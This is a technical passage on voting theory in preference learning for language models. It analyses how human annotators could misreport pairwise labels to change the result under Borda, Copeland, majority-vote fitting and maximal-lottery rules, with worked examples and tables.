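When the number of annotators is even, no single annotator can replace one Condorcet winner directly with another. The winner leads each contest by at least two votes, and one annotator switching sides can only reduce a lead of two to a tie. This makes strategyproofness on the domain easier to satisfy, even for some peculiar rules. One such rule starts with a ticket for each annotator's favourite, which in the electorate of 20 gives six for A, nine for B and five for C. It then removes one of A's tickets because A is the Condorcet winner, and draws from the remaining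 19. This returns B 47% of the time and A and C 26% each. The rule penalises A for beating every other response, yet within the domain no single annotator can gain by lying. Brandt and colleagues exclude such rules by adding a fixed ranking that breaks ties, after which a result like the one for odd numbers holds.

The favourable results no longer hold once the domain is enlarged to include profiles without a Condorcet winner. Take three annotators with the rankings A over B over C, B over C over A, and C over A over B. No response is a Condorcet winner, so a deterministic rule has to choose by some other principle. Suppose it returns C. The first annotator, who likes C least, can report B over A over C. B then beats both rivals by two to one, and any Condorcet-consistent rule must return it. If the rule returns A or B instead, a different annotator can gain by misreporting in the same way.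 Misreporting here creates a Condorcet winner instead of destroying one, so the proof about A and B does not apply, because it assumes that the honest reports have a winner.

Randomising doesn't make the Condorcet rule strategyproof either. Suppose a strategyproof lottery rule puts weight γ on the Condorcet rule whenever a Condorcet winner exists, and weight 1 − γ on random dictatorship. Take any response X in a profile without a Condorcet winner. With an odd number of annotators, some response Y beats X by majority. If everyone in that majority moves Y to the top of their ranking, Y becomes the Condorcet winner, so X receives only the probability that the random-dictatorship part gives it. But nobody has moved a response from one side of X to the other, and under a strategyproof rule such rearrangements can't affect X's probability. X must therefore have had the same probability before the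 change. This holds for every response, so the probabilities in the original profile add up to 1 − γ. They must also add up to 1, so γ is zero.

Brandt and colleagues use this argument to prove that only random dictatorships remain on any larger domain that is connected. Roughly, a domain is connected if small swaps can lead from any profile to any other without leaving it. Adding a single cyclic profile can be enough to rule out all other rules. But if an added profile differs from all the others in at least two annotators' rankings, no annotator can reach it alone, so a rule can return anything there without any annotator gaining by lying.

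### Why nobody can hold annotators to the Condorcet domain

In the running example, the false report moves the profile out of the Condorcet domain. Strategyproofness on the domain covers only false reports that keep the profile inside it, so this lie does not count as a violation. Even if annotators' true preferences always had a Condorcet winner, their reported preferences might not have one.

A developer can't fix this by telling annotators which rankings they may submit. Brandt and colleagues note that the Condorcet domain isn't Cartesian, meaning that it can't be defined by listing the rankings each person is allowed to report. Whether an annotator can report B over C over A and keep the profile inside the domain depends on what everyone else reports.

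Narrower restrictions can apply to each annotator's preferences separately. Suppose the three responses differ only in length, with B short, A medium and C long, and each annotator has an ideal length and likes a response less the further it is from that ideal. Such preferences are called single-peaked. They always produce a Condorcet winner when the number of voters is odd, and Brandt and colleagues credit Moulin with showing in 1980 that attractive strategyproof rules exist for them. The preferences in the running example are single-peaked because nobody ranks A last. The false reports aren't, because someone who likes the short response best can't prefer the long one to the medium one. A developer who trusted that annotators' preferences were single-peaked could therefore reject those reports.

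This check needs more information than most labelling provides. The label "C over A" is ordinary from someone who likes long answers, and looks suspicious only alongside the same person's label for B over A. Some annotators may sincerely prefer both quick and thorough answers to anything in between, and the check would discard their honest labels. Real responses differ in accuracy, tone and content as well as length, so there is no obvious single scale on which to order them.

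### How often a Condorcet winner exists

The proof helps only on prompts where honest preferences have a Condorcet winner, so its practical value depends on how common those prompts are. The most pessimistic answer comes from Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*. The claim in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* that a larger pool of annotators brings cycles misreads their theorem, which holds the number of annotators fixed, at three or more, and lets the number of responses n grow. Then

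P(at least one cycle) ≥ 1 − c₁ · e^(−c₂·n)

for some positive constants c₁ and c₂. In the simplest version every annotator independently draws a ranking, with all rankings equally likely, an assumption that voting theorists call impartial culture. A more general version uses the Luce model, in which each response has a weight and an annotator builds a ranking from the top by repeatedly picking one of the remaining responses with probability proportional to its weight. The weights must stay between two fixed positive limits. If the largest is ten times the smallest, even the worst response beats the best one in the eyes of one annotator in eleven.

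In the Luce model, adding annotators can make cycles rarer. If three responses have weights 3, 2 and 1, a random annotator prefers the first to the second with probability 60%, the second to the third with probability 67%, and the first to the third with probability 75%. With enough annotators, the majorities will almost always follow these preferences, which don't form a cycle. The constants in the Luce version of the theorem depend on the number of annotators, so the theorem gives no fixed guarantee of cycles when the number of annotators grows along with the number of responses.

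With equal weights, every contest is a toss-up however many people vote, but even then a large pool doesn't make cycles certain. Brandl and colleagues cite a result that under impartial culture a Condorcet winner exists at least 63% of the time with seven alternatives. *Probability calculations under the IAC hypothesis* (2012) instead assumes that every division of voters among the six rankings of three alternatives is equally likely, and derives a 1 in 16 chance that a very large electorate has no Condorcet winner. Liu and colleagues got a similar result in a simulation, where about 6% of possible divisions produced a cycle.

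"At least one cycle" is also the wrong event to count when the question is misreporting, because the argument about burying still applies to a Condorcet winner that stands above a cycle. The chance that a Condorcet winner exists does fall towards zero in the model of Liu and colleagues, but far more slowly than the chance of avoiding every cycle. With m annotators it shrinks roughly like

n^(1 − m/⌈m/2⌉)

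where ⌈m/2⌉ is half of m, rounded up. For three annotators the exponent is −½, so a list four times as long has about half the chance of containing a winner. For larger odd groups the exponent approaches −1. The explicit upper bound behind this rate is so loose that for three annotators and a hundred responses it is far above 1 and rules nothing out, though the paper's simulations follow the predicted rate.

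The Condorcet paradox seems to be uncommon in real elections. Brandl and colleagues cite a review by Gehrlein and Lepelley of 37 empirical studies from 1955 to 2009, which concluded that the paradox "probably is not a widespread phenomenon". Todd and Volić (2026), in *BallotRank*, checked thousands of ranked ballots from public elections and online polls. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) covers a wider mix of rankings, including sports results and lists of cities. The table also includes a simulation cited by Brandl and colleagues, in which 15 voters prefer alternatives closer to them in a space of political positions.

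| Data | Share with a Condorcet winner | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 538 US ranked-choice elections | 99.6% | Todd and Volić |
| 1,070 Scottish council elections | 98.7% | Todd and Volić |
| 22,309 online polls | 73.6% | Todd and Volić |
| Mixed real-world rankings | 86% | *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* |
| City rankings within that mix | 37% | *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* |
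| Simulation, 3 alternatives | 98% | Brandl and colleagues |
| Simulation, 50 alternatives | 59% | Brandl and colleagues |

Some cases lack a winner because of ties rather than cycles. In the mixed collection, another 8% of cases have a response that loses to none of its rivals but ties with at least one, leaving 6% where every response loses to at least one other. For city rankings, the figures are 28% and 35%. Ties are more likely with few voters, which may also explain part of the low figure for online polls.

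Most of the conflict comes from the difference in settings. A public election has few candidates and thousands of voters, whose opinions share much of their structure. The theorem concerns a growing list of alternatives ranked by a fixed number of people, whose rankings are independent draws from one distribution with bounded weights. In the simulation with structured preferences, going from 3 to 50 alternatives lowers the share from 98% to 59%, so the length of the list matters even without impartial culture.

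Annotation has features of both settings. The lists that OpenAI's annotators ranked were about as long as a ballot, but few people usually judge any given pair. *Axioms for Defeat in Democratic Elections* (2020) quotes Van Deemen's remark that empirical research on the paradox has mainly studied large elections, so the reassuring figures may not apply to small pools. When a different person labels each pair, cycles can appear even if the population has none, as they did in 18.8% of the honest three-label datasets in the running example. NLHF is closer to the theorem's setting in one respect, because its policies range over every response a model could write.

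The evidence from comparison data is thinner. Pásztor and colleagues write that real preference data often contain cycles, and cite earlier work that observed them in human feedback and in labels produced by language models. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) found cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice test for language models, but its "voters" were six metrics such as accuracy, running time and output length. A subject counted as cyclic if any of the twenty possible trios of metrics produced a cycle among any three models. That criterion is easy to meet, and disagreement between speed and accuracy is weak evidence of disagreement between people. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff* uses data from people, including joke ratings, sushi rankings and judgements of chatbot dialogues. As its reward models distinguished more finely between items, the part of the error that comes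 from inconsistent pooled preferences grew. The number of cycles a developer finds therefore depends partly on which responses the model treats as different. No one seems to have measured how often people's comparisons of language-model answers lack a Condorcet winner.

Near-ties are a reason to expect Condorcet winners to be missing more often among model responses than in elections. *The Probability of Intransitivity in Dice and Close Elections* (2018) considers a large impartial-culture electorate in which every contest is almost tied. The chance of a Condorcet winner among k alternatives is then close to k/2^(k−1), as if each pair were settled by a coin toss, which is 75% for three alternatives and 31% for five. Several samples from the same well-trained model may well be similar enough in quality to produce such near-ties. When a Condorcet winner does exist, close contests also make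 its margins small, so very few annotators need to lie to remove it.

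## Misreporting under Copeland scoring and majority-vote labels

Burying A produces a majority cycle, and Copeland scoring turns that cycle into a tie. Whether the lie benefits B's supporters therefore depends mostly on how the training pipeline breaks ties.

### How a vote on each pair changes the fit

As Halpern and colleagues point out, many developers already take a majority vote on each pair before they fit the reward. Xiao and colleagues, who recommend this step for pairs with several labels, write the loss as

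L(r) = −Σ 1[P(y ≻ y′) > ½] · log σ(r(y) − r(y′))

where the bracketed term is 1 if a majority prefers y and 0 otherwise. Compared with ordinary fitting, the 55% for A over B and the 75% for B over C both become 1. The developer still gets one reward per response and can leave the rest of the pipeline alone, so a pipeline can abandon Borda without abandoning scalar rewards.

On the honest labels this loss has no finite minimum. A wins every contest, so a larger gap in reward always improves the fit. A small penalty (λ/2)·Σ r(y)² fixes this, and the zero-slope condition becomes

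Copeland(y) = Σ σ(r̂(y) − r̂(y′)) + λ·r̂(y)

with the sum over all y′ other than y. As in the Borda proof, adding a comparison of y with itself makes the right side the same increasing function of reward for every response. More wins therefore mean a higher reward.

With λ = 0.01, the honest labels give A a reward of 3.4, B 0 and C −3.4. A's lead over B is now as large as B's lead over C, although the majority margins are 0.10 and 0.50 respectively. With a uniform reference policy and β = 1, the trained policy answers A 97% of the time, compared with 46% under ordinary fitting.

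The equivalence with Copeland assumes that each response can have any reward. Xiao and colleagues report that Ge and colleagues studied the same loss with rewards that must be linear in fixed features. The loss still recovers a full majority ranking, but it can fail to rank a response first when most annotators do. Ge and colleagues proposed a different rule that builds a ranking from the top by Copeland score, allowing only rankings that a linear reward can express and that respect unanimous preferences. That rule repeatedly checks feasibility by linear programming, so a developer can't simply use it as a training loss.

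### Who breaks the tie

Honest reports give A, B and C Copeland scores of 2, 1 and 0. After the 45% bury A, each response has one win. As before, let a B supporter value B at 1, C at 0 and A at a. Honest reporting gets them A, worth a, while an even draw among the three responses is worth (1 + a)/3. Burying A therefore benefits only B supporters for whom a is below ½.

| How the developer breaks the tie | Result of the lie | B supporters who gain |
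|---|---|---|
| Even draw | One third each | Those with a below ½ |
| Fixed order, B first | B | All |
| Fixed order, A first | A | None, as nothing changes |
| Fixed order, C first | C | None, and all lose |
| Highest Borda score | B | All |

A Borda tie-break uses information that Copeland discards, and *The Surprising Effectiveness of SP Voting with Partial Preferences* (2024) uses one in its worked example. The tie-break is a bad choice for the electorate in the running example, because the false reports give B the highest Borda score and B is the winner the misreporting voters wanted.

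In a trained model, the reference policy usually does the job. Equal rewards leave the KL-penalised policy equal to the reference policy, whatever β is. If honesty would make the policy answer A for certain, lying pays when

a < π_ref(B) / (π_ref(B) + π_ref(C))

With a uniform reference, the threshold is again ½. If the untrained model writes B five times as often as C, the threshold rises to about 0.83, and most B supporters probably have a reason to lie. An annotator who has seen many of the model's answers could roughly estimate this ratio.

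The penalty makes less difference than it did under ordinary reward fitting. With λ = 0.01, β = 1 and a uniform reference, the threshold is 0.47, whereas under ordinary fitting it was 0.16 with β = 1 and 0.96 with β = 10. The comparison at equal β is rough, since majority labels also stretch the scale of the rewards, but it shows that the vote doesn't always make lying less attractive. A policy that draws responses in proportion to their Copeland scores would remove the gain from burying A, because burying A doesn't raise B's score.

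### Too few liars, and too much lying

In the electorate of 20, five liars can only tie C with A, so the result depends on how tied contests are treated. If a tie earns nothing, A and B have one win each and C has none. Every B supporter prefers an equal chance of A or B to a certain win for A, so five liars can gain without giving C any chance of winning. If a tie earns half a point, as *The Surprising Effectiveness of SP Voting* allows, A has 1.5 points and still wins. Dropping the tied pair from the reward fit also leaves A ranked first.

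A supporter of B might also go further and report C over B over A, thinking that more support for C does more damage to A. It does no more damage, because the label between A and C is already as unfavourable to A as it can be. It also takes a vote from B in the comparison with C. B leads C by 75 to 25, so if more than 25% of the electorate, all from B's supporters, also place C over B, C beats both rivals and wins outright. The threshold is lower under Borda scoring. If all 45% bury A, C overtakes B once more than 12.5% of the electorate also places C over B.

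Retaliation works as it did under Borda. If the 30% who favour A report A over C over B, C beats B by 55 to 45, but A still wins as long as B's supporters are honest. If B's supporters also misreport by ranking A last, C beats both A and B.

Copies of a response don't change the honest result, because A still beats everything. But they do change the tie. Suppose the pool contains one slightly worse copy of a response, which every annotator ranks directly below the original, and the 45% bury A and any copy of A at the bottom:

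| Pool | A | B | C | Tied for first | B supporters who gain from an even draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 1 | 1 | 1 | A, B and C | Those with a below ½ |
| With a copy of A | 2 | 1 | 2 | A and C | None |
| With a copy of B | 2 | 2 | 1 | A and B | All |
| With a copy of C | 1 | 2 | 2 | B and C | Those with a below ½ |

Each copy of a response gives the original an extra win, and can also give one to a response that beats the original. Duplicating B therefore makes burying safe for everyone who favours B, while duplicating A makes burying useless. The number of liars needed is the same in every row, but the responses the developer samples still affect who gains from lying.

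### Which labels still matter

Every label moves a Borda score a little. Under majority voting, a label matters only if it changes the result of a contest. Suppose a pair receives an odd number m of labels, each from a randomly drawn annotator, and a share p of annotators prefers the first response. One label decides the vote when the other m − 1 split evenly, which happens with probability

(m − 1 choose k) · (p(1 − p))^k, where k = (m − 1)/2

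| Labels on the pair | Chance that one label decides a 55 to 45 contest | Chance that one label decides a 75 to 25 contest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 50% | 38% |
| 5 | 37% | 21% |
| 21 | 16% | 1% |
| 101 | 5% | About 1 in 22 million |

Nearly all influence moves to the close pairs. This does not help B's supporters, because the close pair is A against B, where they already report truthfully, and the label they want to falsify belongs to a lopsided pair. If a fourth response nearly tied with A, they would have a more useful label to falsify.

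Honest annotators lose influence too. The 25% who prefer C to both rivals give C some Borda points, but under majority voting their labels for C have no effect. Their vote for A over B, however, decides the outcome.

These results are less clear-cut when each pair gets only a few labels. Suppose all 45% bury A, the developer draws annotators at random separately for each pair, and the policy picks the option with the highest reward, choosing at random with equal probabilities in a cycle. The threshold for a, which was 0.22 with one label per pair, rises to 0.32 with three labels and ½ with unlimited labels. More labels make the honest result more reliably A, which is good for the majority but gives B's supporters less to lose by lying.

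### Softer ways to count wins

A developer might dislike a rule that lets one label turn a win into a loss. *A comparative analysis of rank aggregation methods for the partial label ranking* (2025) includes a Copeland variant that treats a contest as a tie if the winning share falls within a tolerance band around half.

Suppose the band runs from 44% to 56%. A's 55% against B then counts as a tie, so honest reports give A and B 1.5 points each and C none. If 19% of annotators bury A, A's share against C falls to 56%, which is also a tie. The scores become 1 for A, 1.5 for B and 0.5 for C, and B wins outright. All B supporters gain, and they need fewer liars than under plain Copeland. The band makes each step in the scores smaller, but it also discards the narrow majority that made A the Condorcet winner, and the argument that no lie can make B win relied on that majority.

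An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026), in *Differential Voting*, take another approach and replace the vote with a smooth loss on individual labels. With Δ for the difference in reward between the two responses, and y equal to 1 or −1 according to which one the annotator picked, the loss is

−y · s(Δ) + (λ/2) · Δ²

Here s is an S-shaped function that levels off for large gaps, so widening a clear win brings almost no further benefit. They call the result soft Copeland. They prove that for a single pair, the best Δ always has the sign that the majority favours, and that as s approaches a sharp step, summing s over a response's opponents gives a Copeland count. But in that count, the response with the higher *fitted reward* wins each contest, and when annotators' majorities form a cycle, at least one of those results must contradict the majority.

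The loss does depend on the size of majorities. Averaged over annotators, the first term for a pair becomes −M(y, y′)·s(Δ), so B's margin of 0.50 over C gets five times the weight of A's margin of 0.10 over B. After the lie, C also leads A by 0.40. If each pair comes up equally often and the penalty is very small, the best fit reverses the contests with the smallest total margin, here only A over B, and ranks B first, then C, then A. The Kemeny rule, which picks the ranking that contradicts the fewest individual judgements, gives the same result. An and colleagues treat that rule as a separate target with its own loss. The 45% then get B for certain, whereas true Copeland scoring gives them only a tie.

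### Whether a lie is hard to find

In 1989 Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick proposed computational difficulty as a defence against strategic voting, since a profitable lie may exist but take too long to find. Their paper also showed that plain Copeland scoring offers no such protection against a single liar. The liar puts their favourite first and fills the remaining places one at a time, each time choosing any response that would not outscore the favourite from that place. This works because a response's score depends only on which others the liar ranks below it, not on their order. The same procedure works for Borda.

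Second-order Copeland breaks ties by adding up the Copeland scores of the opponents each response has beaten. A response's standing then depends on how its defeated opponents did against everyone else, so the liar can't judge one position at a time. *Complexity of and Algorithms for Borda Manipulation* (Davies, Katsirelos and colleagues, 2011) lists it among the rules for which even a lone manipulator faces an NP-hard problem, meaning that no known method solves every large case quickly. In the running example, all three responses remain tied after the lie, because each has beaten one opponent with one win.

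Davies and colleagues proved that Borda manipulation becomes NP-hard with just two manipulators. The difficulty is in coordinating the ballots. In one of their examples, two honest voters have given four candidates 3, 4, 5 and 0 points, and the manipulators want the candidate with 0 points to win. If each manipulator ranks the other candidates in reverse order of their current scores, they need three ballots. Two are enough if the manipulators choose different rankings that leave all four candidates on 6 points, and the tie-break favours their candidate.

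They then tested how much this difficulty matters. Their best method calculates how many points each rival can still receive without overtaking the favourite and divides that by the number of ballots left to fill for that rival. The rival with the highest result gets the largest score that doesn't put it ahead of the favourite. They tried the method on elections with 4 to 128 candidates. They could establish the smallest possible number of manipulators for 32,502 elections with independent random votes, and the method achieved that number in 99% of them. When votes tended to resemble one another, it did so in 99.7%.

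The hardness results matter even less for annotation than these tests suggest. They describe how the computation needed to find a successful manipulation grows with the number of candidates, but an annotator who ranks nine responses has only 362,880 possible rankings, and a computer can check them all. A more serious obstacle for a dishonest annotator is not knowing other people's labels. Davies and colleagues don't account for this, because they assume that the manipulators know the scores from all the other votes.

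### Voting over whole policies

Copeland scoring needs a list of responses to compare. In a task with many steps, people may care about the whole pattern of behaviour, so the alternatives are complete policies. *Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) studies this case in Markov decision processes, where an agent moves between states by choosing actions. Everyone faces the same states and actions but has their own reward function.

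There are infinitely many policies, so nobody can rank them on a ballot. Alamdari and colleagues represent each policy by how often it takes each action in each state. These frequencies form a point in a bounded region, and a person's rank for a policy becomes the fraction of the region's volume occupied by policies they like less. A policy's Borda score is the sum of these fractions over all the people.

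| Rule | Policy it selects | Difficulty of finding it |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional veto core | One that no group can block, where for example 60% of people can block a policy if they all prefer more than 40% of policies to it | Polynomial time, given a way to estimate volumes |
| Quantile fairness | One that everyone prefers to as large a share of all policies as possible | Polynomial time, given a way to estimate volumes |
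| Approval | One with the most approvals, where people approve policies that they rank above a set share of the others | NP-hard if that share is above 7/8 |
| Plurality | One that is the favourite of the most people | NP-hard, even to approximate well |
| Borda | One with the highest total of volume ranks | Unknown, though Alamdari and colleagues suspect NP-hard |

Copeland isn't among them. A small case that they use for another purpose gives one reason to doubt that it would adapt well. Each of three people has a different favourite among three actions and doesn't value the other two. Any policy gives some action positive probability, and splitting that probability between the other two actions benefits two of the three people. Every policy therefore loses to another by majority vote, so a Copeland rule would be choosing among cycles from the start.

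The table shows how hard it is, in the worst case, for the developer to compute the honest result, not how hard it is for someone to lie successfully. Alamdari and colleagues used integer programming for the harder rules and solved each test problem, with 243 states, six actions and up to ten people, in under ten minutes. They expect to need better algorithms for problems beyond thousands of people, states and actions.

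Their rules block one kind of misreport. Doubling all of one's rewards changes the policy that maximises the sum of rewards, but it does not affect any rule in the table because it leaves the person's ranking of policies the same. A person can still misstate the ranking itself. Alamdari and colleagues conjecture, by analogy with the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, that no reasonable rule in their setting is strategyproof, but they suggest that lying would be difficult if a system inferred people's rewards from their behaviour. Liars would then have to act so that the inferred reward produced a false ranking of policies, and that ranking produced a better result for them. Alamdari and colleagues offer no proof or test of this. The difficulty would also offer little protection in pairwise labelling, where an annotator who wants to report C over A only has to click on C.

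## Misreporting under maximal lotteries and Nash learning

Burying A produces a three-way tie under Copeland scoring. A maximal lottery also uses the size of each majority, so it needs no tie-break here, and it gives B's supporters a better result than an even draw among the three would.

### How a maximal lottery divides a cycle

When majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, the lottery has to include all three responses. If it left out C, it would do best to return A every time, since A beats B, and an opponent could then win by naming C. It also has to break even on average against each response. A lottery always breaks even against itself, so if it beat one of its own responses on average, it would have to lose to another. Breaking even against A and against B requires

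p(B) · M(A, B) = p(C) · M(C, A)

p(A) · M(A, B) = p(C) · M(B, C)

and together these give

p(A) : p(B) : p(C) = M(B, C) : M(C, A) : M(A, B)

After the 45% bury A, A leads B by 0.10, B leads C by 0.50 and C leads A by 0.40. The lottery gives each response a probability proportional to the margin between the other two, so it returns A 50% of the time, B 40% and C 10%.

As before, let a B supporter value B at 1, C at 0 and A at a. Honesty gets them A, worth a, and the lie gets them 0.40 + 0.50a, so the lie pays if a is below 0.8. Under Copeland scoring with an even draw, it paid only if a was below ½. The maximal lottery is the more manipulable of the two here because C, the outcome that makes lying risky, comes up only one time in ten. For any such cycle the lie pays when

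a < M(C, A) / (M(C, A) + M(A, B))

where both margins are the reported ones. If A led B by only 0.02, the threshold would be 0.95.

In the electorate of 20, the result depends on how many of the nine B supporters lie:

| Number burying A | A | B | C | Liars do better than under honesty if a is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | 100% | 0% | 0% | No change |
| 5 | 83% to 100% | 0% | 0% to 17% | Never |
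| 6 | 71.4% | 14.3% | 14.3% | 0.50 |
| 7 | 62.5% | 25% | 12.5% | 0.67 |
| 8 | 55.6% | 33.3% | 11.1% | 0.75 |
| 9 | 50% | 40% | 10% | 0.80 |

With five liars, C ties with A and more than one lottery is maximal. The sixth liar creates the cycle and takes a risk, because C becomes as likely as B. The seventh takes no risk, because their lie makes B more likely and C less likely, which is better for a B supporter however much they value A. Once enough people have lied to create a cycle, every other B supporter has a reason to lie too.

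Paraphrases matter much less under maximal lotteries than under the other rules. Brandl and colleagues prove that, within a broad class of rules, only maximal lotteries meet two consistency requirements. First, if two separate groups of annotators would each get the same lottery, the combined group must get it too. Second, if every annotator ranks several variants of a response next to one another, adding or removing variants must not change the probability of any other response. So A keeps its 50% and B its 40% however many paraphrases of C the pool contains. Brandl and colleagues justify the requirements partly as protection against a planner who deliberately splits up the electorate or adds variants. A developer has this kind of influence when choosing which responses to sample.

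### Voting against one's own favourite

Under Borda and Copeland, a B supporter who buried A and also placed C over B did not help B. Under a maximal lottery, the same report can help B a great deal. Suppose all of the 45% who support B bury A, and some of them, a share s of the whole electorate, report C over B over A. B's margin over C falls to 0.50 − 2s, and the other two margins don't change.

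| Share s also placing C over B | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| 10% | 37.5% | 50% | 12.5% |
| 20% | 16.7% | 66.7% | 16.7% |
| Just under 25% | About 0% | About 80% | About 20% |
| Over 25% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The gain over honest reporting is (0.40 − 0.50a)/(1 − 2s). As before, people with a below 0.8 gain, and their gain nearly doubles as s approaches 25%. Just above 25%, C beats both rivals and the misreporters get the response they like least. In the electorate of 20, four such reports raise B's probability to 67%. A fifth makes B and C tie, and the maximal lotteries then range from 80% B to 100% C. A sixth makes C the winner, so misreporting this way is unwise without a very good idea of the count.

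The example also shows that maximal lotteries aren't monotonic. A rule is monotonic if moving a response up in someone's ranking, with the order of the others unchanged, never lowers its probability. If the four annotators who placed C over B restore B to first place, B's probability falls from 67% to 40%. Kim and colleagues list monotonicity among the properties that the Borda rule has and maximal lotteries lack.

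This follows from the cycle formula, in which B's weight is the margin of C over A, which doesn't involve B, and A's weight is the margin of B over C. In the game, C is the only response that beats A, so naming A is risky only if the opponent might name C. A larger margin of B over C makes it riskier for the opponent to name C and therefore safer to name A, so extra support for B against C helps A.

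This affects honest annotators as well. While the reported majorities form a cycle, additional sincere labels preferring B to C make the policy return B less often. This would be hard for a developer to explain to the annotators who supplied those labels.

Retaliation backfires in a similar way. Suppose the 30% who favour A respond to the lie by burying B, reporting A over C over B. Each of them who does so lowers B's margin over C, which makes B *more* likely and A less likely. Once more than 25% have done it, C wins outright. By honestly labelling B over C, the A supporters were already helping A as much as they could with those labels.

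### When one lottery counts as better than another

So far, whether an annotator benefits from lying has depended on a, which can't be inferred from a ranking. Most theorems avoid utilities and use the ranking alone to define when an annotator prefers one lottery to another. Brandt, Lederer and Suksompong (2022) use three such definitions in *Incentives in Social Decision Schemes with Pairwise Comparison Preferences*.

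Under stochastic dominance (SD), lottery p is at least as good as lottery q if, for every response x, p gives at least as much probability as q to the responses that the annotator ranks above x. This holds exactly when p's expected utility is at least as high as q's for every utility function that fits the ranking. Many pairs of lotteries are not comparable. When the 45% bury A, the chance of getting B rises from 0 to 40%, but the chance of getting either B or A falls from 100% to 90%, so neither lottery dominates.

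Under pairwise comparison (PC), an annotator prefers lottery p to lottery q if, when one response is drawn from each, they would choose the response from p more often than the one from q. Side-by-side comparison of two language models' answers is a familiar version of this test. By this standard the lie succeeded, because a B supporter comparing the model trained on the false labels with the one trained on honest labels would prefer the first model's answer 40% of the time, prefer the second's 10% of the time, and see the same answer otherwise. PC can compare any two lotteries, but it ignores how much better one response is than another, and the resulting preferences can be intransitive.

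PC1 applies the same test only when at least one of the two lotteries always returns the same response. The annotator then only needs to know whether the other lottery is more likely to return a better response or a worse one. PC1 treats all other pairs as not comparable.

When some lotteries are not comparable, strategyproofness has a weak and a strong version. A rule is weakly strategyproof if no annotator can get a strictly better lottery by lying. The strong version, used in the results on the Condorcet domain, also rules out lies that lead to a lottery not comparable to the one from reporting honestly.

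Brandt and colleagues state that maximal lotteries are weakly strategyproof under PC1 but not strategyproof under PC. Weak strategyproofness under PC1 has a short proof, at least when honest reports have a Condorcet winner A. Take an odd number of annotators, count margins in votes, and let q be the lottery after one annotator lies.

1. Since q is maximal, it can't lose to A on average in the reported margins.
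2. Responses that the liar truly prefers to A trailed it by at least one vote. The liar already ranked them above A, so they still do.
3. Responses that the liar likes less than A also trailed by at least one vote. One switched vote changes a margin by two, so they can now lead A by at most one.
4. The average margin of q over A is therefore at most q(worse than A) − q(better than A). As it can't be negative, the lottery is at least as likely to return something worse than A as something better.

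With an even number of annotators, one liar can only produce a tie, so q never returns anything the liar prefers to A. The same reasoning in reverse applies to lies that turn a lottery into a deterministic outcome.

A group of liars can move a margin by much more than two votes, and then the argument gives a weaker limit:

q(B) · M(A, B) ≤ q(C) · M(C, A)

again using the reported margins. In the running example both sides equal 0.04. B can be up to four times as likely as C because the group turned A's lead over C into a deficit four times the size of A's lead over B.

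Brandl and colleagues cite earlier work by Peyre for the claim that maximal lotteries cannot be manipulated when there is a strict Condorcet winner. The claim holds for one annotator who compares lotteries by PC, but not for the 45%, who gain by that standard although A is a strict Condorcet winner. It can also fail for a lone annotator with ordinary utilities. Take three annotators, one from each group in the running example, so that A beats both rivals by two to one. If the B supporter buries A, all margins in the resulting cycle are equal and each response gets probability one third. By PC, this lottery is no better and no worse than A, but the liar gains in expected utility if a is below ½. Brandl and colleagues also report that maximal lotteries satisfy ST-group-strategyproofness, a much weaker standard for groups that the lie by the 45% doesn't violate.

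When truthful reports produce no Condorcet winner, a single annotator can gain by misreporting, whatever utilities fit their true ranking. In an example from Brandt and colleagues, two of five annotators rank A over B over C, two rank B over C over A, and one ranks C over A over B. The maximal lottery is 60% A, 20% B and 20% C. If one of the two annotators who rank A last reports C over A over B instead, the lottery becomes 20% A, 20% B and 60% C. The probability of their favourite, B, is unchanged, and 40 percentage points move from their last choice, A, to their second, C.

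| Lie | SD | PC | PC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% bury A in the running example | Not comparable | Gain | Gain |
| One of three annotators buries A | Not comparable | No gain or loss | No gain or loss |
| One of five annotators lies in an honest cycle | Gain | Gain | Not comparable |

The last row means that maximal lotteries fail even the weak version of strategyproofness under stochastic dominance. Such cases aren't rare. Brandt and colleagues cite a later study by Brandl, Brandt and Stricker, which found that someone can gain under PC in most profiles where every response loses to another by majority.

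Abstaining is a separate strategy from misreporting. Under maximal lotteries, an annotator who compares lotteries by PC never gains by withholding their whole ranking, whereas every deterministic Condorcet-consistent rule sometimes rewards abstention. This result does not cover skipping single comparisons, which an annotator who labels pairs can also do. If most B supporters skipped the comparison between A and C, A would lead C by only 30% to 25% of the electorate, and false labels from a little over 5% of the electorate could reverse that lead.

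### Whether a better rule exists

Brandt and colleagues prove that with four or more responses and any odd number of annotators from five up, no Condorcet-consistent rule is strategyproof under PC. With three responses, there is a Condorcet-consistent rule that is strategyproof. It returns the Condorcet winner if there is one and otherwise picks one of the three uniformly at random, with adjustments for tied majorities. In the running example, burying A makes this rule choose each response with probability one third, so even the 45% acting together are no more likely to get something better than A than something worse.

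The even draw also helps with longer lists. *Weak Strategyproofness in Randomized Social Choice* (Brandt and Lederer, 2024) studies the weak standard under stochastic dominance, where a lie counts only if it helps for every utility function that fits the ranking. A rule that returns the Condorcet winner if there is one, and otherwise draws evenly among all responses, meets this standard for any number of responses. But when there is no Condorcet winner, the draw includes even responses that everyone considers worse than some particular alternative, so a language model could answer with gibberish.

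They show that a large family of score-based rules is also weakly strategyproof. Such a rule returns each response with probability proportional to its score. Swapping two neighbours in a ranking may change only their own scores, can't lower the score of the response that moves up, and can't change one of the two scores without the other. Leaving aside scores of zero and infinity, the proof has three cases:

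- If a lie raises the total of all scores, the liar's favourite loses probability, because no lie can raise its score.
- If the total falls, the liar's least-liked response gains probability, because no lie can lower its score.
- If the total stays the same, go down the liar's true ranking to the first response whose score has changed. Its score must have fallen.

In each case, some utility function that fits the liar's ranking makes the lie a loss.

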